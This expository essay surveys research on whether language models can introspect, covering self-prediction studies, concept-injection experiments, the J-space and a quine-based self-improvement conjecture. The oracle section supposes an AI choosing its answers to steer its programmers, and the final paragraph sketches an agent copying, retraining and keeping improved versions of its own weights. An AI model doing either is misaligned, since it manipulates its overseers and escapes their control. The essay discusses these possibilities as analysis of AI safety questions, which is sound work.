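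A language model would therefore need its weights to learn much about its own behaviour, but it can't read them, even though it runs on them. To produce a token, the computer passes the input through a series of layers and multiplies it by different weights in each. The weights aren't part of the input, so the model can't look one up the way a program looks up a value in memory. Pasting them into the input wouldn't help much. Even if each weight took up only one token, a model with 70 billion weights and room for a million tokens could read only one weight in 70,000.

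A language model's weights, its input and the random numbers used to pick tokens together determine its output, apart from small rounding differences between machines. As with an agent that knows its own code, a correct self-prediction therefore adds essentially no bits to these, and the remaining question is how much usable information the model can get about its own behaviour.

### Whether a predictor needs a separate model of itself

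Suppose developers train a system only to predict text from the internet, and some of that text is the system's own output. To predict that part well, it has to predict itself. People disagree about whether this would give it a concept of itself.

One side uses the redundancy argument to predict what training will produce. It argues that the system already encodes its own process and has no reason to encode it twice. Suppose its prediction machinery takes a million bits to describe. A second description, stored with its knowledge of the world, could take another million, but a note that a certain author "predicts the way I do" might take fifty. Training tends to favour simple solutions, so it should produce the note rather than a second description. A system with such a note would identify itself with something in the world, much as a person does.

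The other side replies that a file compressor such as zip gets no special help compressing its own source code. That comparison is weak, because programmers write zip by hand, whereas training produces both a language model's machinery and its knowledge. A better objection is that the model would do terribly at working out hidden weights from the rest. Defenders of the first view answer that the system needs to understand only its output, not its weights.

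The most convincing objection concerning the note is that the predictor may have nothing to match with the author it reads about, because it never encounters its own machinery as an object. Someone who keeps seeing a stapler in different parts of an office may conclude that people are moving a single stapler around, but she has to recognise a stapler each time. Without anything to match, the predictor could predict the author easily and still have no idea that the author is itself, as Perry followed the trail of sugar without realising that he was leaving it.

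The first side seems right that the saving is available, and the second side seems right that nothing guarantees the system will find it. The order of the layers is a further obstacle, because earlier layers can't use a result from the last few layers until the next token. A model might therefore need a second copy of some of its machinery earlier in the network, even though an engineer would call that copy redundant.

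The dispute bears on a proposal for a safe oracle, an AI that only answers questions. An oracle that understood the effects of its answers might choose them for those effects. To do so, it would have to know both what it was doing, such as writing a 0 in some register, and what would follow, such as programmers reading the register and changing their plans. Keeping knowledge of the consequences out of its data would be very hard. One person in the discussion had worked for a firm that removed personal details from its advertising data to the legal standard, and later found that it could still narrow down any customer to about three people. The proposal is instead to keep the oracle from knowing what it is doing, so that it would know a great deal about the world but not that it was part of it.

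Critics object that nobody knows how to build an oracle without self-knowledge, because a predictor that affects the world can often predict it better by knowing that it does. Making the oracle deterministic wouldn't be enough, since an agent with a clear concept of its own actions can be deterministic too. Limiting the size of the self-model wouldn't work either, because an oracle that believed the single sentence "I am a predictive model, probably running on some hardware" could start looking for itself in news stories about AI projects. Current language models don't meet the proposal's condition of lacking self-knowledge, because their developers train them to say what they are.

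### Predicting one's own answers

A model that correctly gives its own name may only be repeating its training data. To test for privileged access, researchers train model B on examples of model A's behaviour, then compare how well the two models predict what A will do. If A does better, it presumably has information that the examples didn't give B. Nisbett and Wilson applied the same standard when they compared people's explanations of their own behaviour with observers' guesses.

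In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) turned this comparison into a general test of introspection. They credit Kadavath and colleagues (2022) with a similar comparison, limited to whether models know which questions they can answer. In one example, a model that would complete "Near the summits of Mount" with "Fuji" should predict "u" when asked for the second character of its answer. The researchers asked for a property of the answer so that the model couldn't succeed simply by completing the sentence, and they didn't let it write out any reasoning first.

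Without special training, the models did about as well as someone who always guessed the most common answer. The researchers then trained each model on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour, trained other models on the same examples, and tested them all on new sets of questions.

| What the models predicted | The model itself | An outside model |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B's short answers | 48.5% correct | 31.8% (GPT-4o) |
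| GPT-4o's short answers | 49.4% correct | 36.6% (Llama 70B) |
| Whether Llama 70B would give in to hints or challenges such as "Are you sure?" | 74.5% correct | 76.5% (GPT-4o) |

Each model was better than the other at predicting its own short answers, so a difference in general ability can't explain the first two rows. More data didn't close the gap either, as GPT-4o's accuracy in predicting Llama levelled off at 35.2% after 10,000 examples in a separate check. But the advantage disappeared when the researchers asked about giving in to pressure, and GPT-3.5 had an advantage of only 0.8 percentage points even on short answers.

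The models also seemed able to predict how likely their answers were. If a model asked to name an animal answers "cat" 60% of the time, "bear" 30% and "bat" 10%, it should predict "a" as the second character with a probability of 70%. On questions of this kind, training reduced the average gap between Llama's predictions and its real frequencies from 23.0 points to 8.7, while the gap for an outside model predicting Llama's answers only fell to 21.3. The training examples gave only the most likely answers, not their frequencies. Llama improved less on other kinds of question.

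In a further experiment, Binder and colleagues took the version of GPT-4o that had learned to predict itself and changed its behaviour by training it on 1,000 answers from another model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with no new examples of self-prediction. Where its behaviour had changed, its predictions matched the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old behaviour 21.7%. A memorised list of facts about itself would have gone out of date. The model seems to work out at least some of its predictions from its current weights, which keeps its self-model up to date without further training in self-prediction.

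Binder and colleagues suggest that the model simulates itself, with some layers working out "Fuji" and later ones picking out the "u". This would explain why the models failed to predict the length of their answers or the name of the main character in a story they would write. A model can compute a one-word answer within its layers, but not hundreds of words that each depend on the ones before.

If self-simulation is the mechanism, the model needs very little concept of itself. In *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026), Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel argue that introspection requires both privileged access and second-order computation, meaning computation about the model's own states. They accept that self-simulation meets the first requirement, because the prompt doesn't reveal the simulated answer. Whether it meets the second is less clear, because finding the second letter of "Fuji" is the same task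 no matter who would have said "Fuji".

The model's access is also privileged only over that of observers who have nothing but examples of its behaviour. An engineer with the weights can predict the model's behaviour correctly almost every time by running it, while the model's own predictions are correct 48.5% of the time.

### Similar models and outside observers

A model might predict its own behavior better than another model does only because the other model is less similar to it. Having Llama and GPT-4o predict each other doesn't rule this out, because each is equally unlike the other. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (Song, Mahowald and Hu, 2025) therefore included nearly identical models, such as versions of one model that differed only in the random numbers their training started from.

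The study tested 21 openly available models from four families, with between 1.5 billion and 405 billion weights, without extra training. It measured each model's preference between a grammatical sentence and an ungrammatical one directly, by comparing the probabilities the model gave them, and also by asking the model a question such as "Which sentence is a better English sentence?" If models introspect, a model's answers should match its own probabilities better than they match those of a very similar model.

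Song and colleagues started with 1,048 pairs of sentences and kept the 294 on which the models disagreed enough to be informative. A model's answers correlated weakly with its own probabilities, never above 0.25. Its answers matched the probabilities of more similar models better, but after adjusting for similarity, the researchers found no additional advantage when the probabilities were the model's own. They found the same in four sets of 1,000 word-prediction questions, including some made of random words, which had no correct answer that all the models could have learned.

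These results don't contradict those of Binder and colleagues, whose models also did badly before training. A model can judge a sentence from what it knows about English without consulting its own probabilities, just as Clare can answer a question about her beliefs by looking at the weather. Song and colleagues have good evidence that models don't judge grammar by reading those probabilities, but weaker evidence about what models can do when asked about themselves. They also accept that larger, closed models might do better. Their criticism of the earlier experiment still applies, and the obvious next step is to train a near-twin of A on A's behaviour and compare the two.

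Some facts about a model aren't available inside it. One is the sampling temperature, which controls how randomly the computer picks from the probabilities the model produces. The computer applies this setting after the last layer, so it leaves traces only in the text. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) describes a later study by Song and others that tested whether models could report their own temperature. After writing a "crazy" sentence, a model generally reported a high temperature whatever the real setting. Another model given only the prompt and the sentence judged the temperature just as well.

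*The Agent That Doesn't Know Itself* (Waites, 2026) gives an anecdote about a similar gap, from one conversation with one agent. When a conversation grows too long for a model, other software may compact it, replacing the earlier messages with a summary. Waites had just watched this happen to an agent he was testing, and asked whether it had experienced compaction. It said no. When he asked where the summary had come from, it confidently described it as a briefing that the system provides at the start of a conversation. After he added the number of compactions to its input, it answered correctly. Its mistake is easy to understand, because compaction had removed the messages that would have shown that the conversation began without a summary.

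### Concepts inserted into a model

*Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) argues that accurate answers alone seldom establish introspection, because a model can often get them some other way. For example, Betley and colleagues trained models to write insecure code and found that the models would then describe their code as insecure. Song and colleagues suggest that the models may already have read text that linked such code with such descriptions. Singh and colleagues describe another experiment, in which researchers chose five hidden preferences at random and trained a model on 5,000 choices that followed them. Existing text couldn't reveal those preferences, but a statistician could estimate all five from the choices, so even a perfect report from the model wouldn't show privileged access.

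*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) avoids this problem by changing the state the model has to report. As a model processes text, each layer produces a long list of numbers called activations, which hold what the model has worked out so far. Lindsey found the pattern for "dust" by recording the activations after the prompt "Tell me about dust" and subtracting the average activations for other words. He then told the model that he might insert a thought, added the pattern to its activations in some trials, and asked whether it noticed anything.

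To succeed, the model had to say that it detected a thought before mentioning the concept, and then name the concept correctly. If it had mentioned the concept first, it could have inferred the thought from the word in its own answer.

Claude Opus 4.1, one of the two best models, succeeded in about 20% of trials when Lindsey used the best layer and strength. When he inserted nothing, the production models (those Anthropic releases to users) gave no false alarms in 100 trials, so their true false-alarm rate is probably below 3%. If he inserted a concept in half of all trials, a yes from Opus 4.1 would almost always be right, but a no would be right only about 56% of the time, counting every failure as a no. Some versions trained to avoid refusing requests often gave false alarms. Models trained only to predict text did too, and none of them did better than chance.

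Lindsey checked whether the inserted patterns made the model more likely to say yes in general. They didn't make it say yes more often to unrelated questions that it normally answered with no. The wording of the question mattered more. When he asked only "Are you experiencing anything unusual?", without explaining the experiment, the share of yeses rose from 20% to 42% after an insertion, but only 2 of 50 answers suggested that the model had noticed the concept.

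In another experiment, Lindsey inserted an out-of-place word, "bread", as if it were the model's own answer. When asked about it, the model responded that the word was an accident. But if he also inserted the activation pattern for "bread" earlier in the conversation, the model described the word as intended. It seems to have checked its earlier activations as well as the text. People who defended a photograph they had rejected apparently didn't make the corresponding check, or made it badly. The model's check can also be fooled, as it was here by the pattern Lindsey inserted.

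Noticing a change and identifying it are different abilities. When Lindsey inserted random patterns, which had to be stronger to have any effect, the model reported a thought in 9 of 100 trials. The words it offered, such as "mirror" and "Pennsylvania", had no apparent connection with the patterns. In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026), Lederman and Mahowald examine Lindsey's demonstration and conclude that this kind of introspection is content-agnostic. *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026) cites a study by Fornasiere and colleagues, which reports that models can recognise random noise added to their activations. Because noise has no content to name, a model that detects it is noticing a change without identifying any content.

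Other follow-ups from 2026 have mixed results. Singh and colleagues trained a linear probe (a simple weighted sum) to make the same predictions as the models from the input alone, before any layer had processed it. The probe did as well as the model in the tests they studied, so the answers must have been available in the questions. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) presents more favourable evidence, from tasks designed around models' arbitrary preferences. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) shows that extra training can make a model's reports depend on the internal signals they describe, but leaves open whether models have privileged access without that training.

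The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls the evidence mixed. Another survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), concludes that privileged access is possible for certain tasks under favourable conditions but is neither universal nor reliable. That conclusion seems fair, particularly since the best success rate for inserted concepts is one in five.

### What a model can put into words

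In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic asked which of a model's activations it is able to talk about. Their method estimates how a small change in the activations at one layer would affect what the model says, now or later in the text:

J = average of ∂h_final / ∂h.

Here h stands for the activations at that layer, h_final for those at the last layer at the same position or a later one, and the average covers many positions in a thousand prompts. Multiplying h by J and applying the model's usual final step gives a ranked list of words the model is disposed to say. Averaging separates what the model could say in many contexts from what it is about to say in this one. The researchers call the corresponding patterns the J-space.

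Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes one of its experiments, in which researchers asked the model to think of a sport and then name it. Before the model answered, "Soccer" was at the top of the list. When the researchers replaced the "Soccer" pattern with an equally strong "Rugby" pattern, the model said it had been thinking of rugby. The report therefore depended on the pattern, as Lindsey's method also requires.

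Models use the same patterns to reason. Given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the model answered 8, and "spider" appeared in the J-space although it was in neither the question nor the answer. When the researchers replaced "spider" with "ant" there, the model answered 6. Removing the J-space reduced multi-step reasoning almost to zero, but the model still wrote fluently and answered multiple-choice questions about as well as before.

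According to Anthropic, the J-space accounts for under a tenth of the model's internal activity and can hold a few dozen concepts at once. Gurnee and colleagues found it by looking for patterns that the model could put into words, so it isn't surprising that the model can report them. It is more interesting that the model uses the same patterns for so many other purposes. The method mainly covers concepts that correspond to a single token, and its results are hard to interpret in roughly the first third of the layers.

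Two of the experiments bear on the dispute about predictors, although they concern knowledge of the world. The researchers asked the model for the capital, language, continent and currency of France, and swapped "France" for "China" in the J-space. All four answers changed to match China, so the model was using one shared representation, as the first side would expect. They also gave the model a passage in Spanish and swapped "Spanish" for "French". The model answered "French" when asked to name the language, but still wrote fluent Spanish when asked to continue the passage. The process that continued the passage was therefore using information about its language that the edit didn't reach, so information can be present in a network without being available to every process in it.

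The second side gets some support from the effects of training a text-predicting model to act as an assistant. In one of Anthropic's examples, a user mentions taking a dangerous dose of medicine, apparently unaware of the danger. The word "WARNING" appears in the assistant's J-space while it is still reading the message, whereas in the model before this training, it appears only once the model starts to write its reply. Both versions have a J-space, but the later training seems to give it a particular character's point of view. This fits Lindsey's finding that models trained only to predict text could not detect inserted concepts, though those models may also have been worse at following his instructions.

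### A proposed threshold for self-improvement

*Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) connects introspection with the mathematics of quines. It starts from John von Neumann's work on machines that build other machines. Von Neumann thought that machines below a certain level of complexity could build only simpler ones, while machines above it could build others at least as complex as themselves. His self-reproducing machine had one part that built whatever a blueprint described, another that copied the blueprint, a controller, and a blueprint of all three. Like the clerk's second line, the blueprint served both as instructions to follow and as material to copy.

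Zhang and colleagues replace the part that builds with one that simulates. Their program does three things:

1. It simulates its own code for a limited number of steps.
2. It scores the result.
3. It changes the code to improve the score.

The recursion theorem guarantees that such a program exists, as long as the scoring and the changes are computable and always finish. The theorem does not establish whether an AI needs a program like this to keep improving itself.

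| Claim | Status |
|---|---|
| A program can simulate, score and rewrite its own code | Follows from the recursion theorem, under the conditions above |
| A program of this kind can turn into any other program through a finite series of changes | Theorem, for programs in a standard form |
| A self-contained program that can deliberately change every part of itself must contain both working code and a description of it | Theorem |
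| No general method can decide whether a change is an improvement | Theorem |
| A system can sustain its own improvement only if it starts with this structure | Conjecture |
| Current language models have only "quasi-introspection" | Judgement from a review of experiments |

Zhang and colleagues are clear about most of these distinctions. They call the threshold a conjecture and say that the recursion theorem doesn't show that any language model works this way. They also accept that having the structure wouldn't guarantee better performance.

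The theorem about reaching any other program is weaker than it may sound, because "any other program" includes all the worse ones, and a program that changed its code at random could eventually reach every program too. Improvement depends almost entirely on how changes are chosen and scored, which the construction takes as given. Also, if the simulated copy begins by simulating itself, it will use up its limited steps before it does anything worth scoring. A useful version would have to simulate itself doing some other task, such as solving a set of test problems.

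Evolution poses a problem for the broader idea that improvement requires introspection. Zhang and colleagues explain that von Neumann's machine could evolve if random errors changed its blueprint and some of the changes helped. Bacteria evolve in a similar way, and they carry a description of themselves in their DNA but don't simulate their own behaviour. A defender of the conjecture can reply that it concerns a single system that improves itself deliberately, not a population that improves by trial and error.

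Where we draw the boundary of the system also matters. A language model can't read its weights as it runs, but its developers keep them in a file. An agent with access to that file could copy it, train the copy, test it and keep whichever version did better. Like the robot with the mirror, the agent would get its description of itself from outside the part that does the thinking. A system that includes the file and the training software might have the structure Zhang and colleagues require, even if the model inside it failed every test of introspection.
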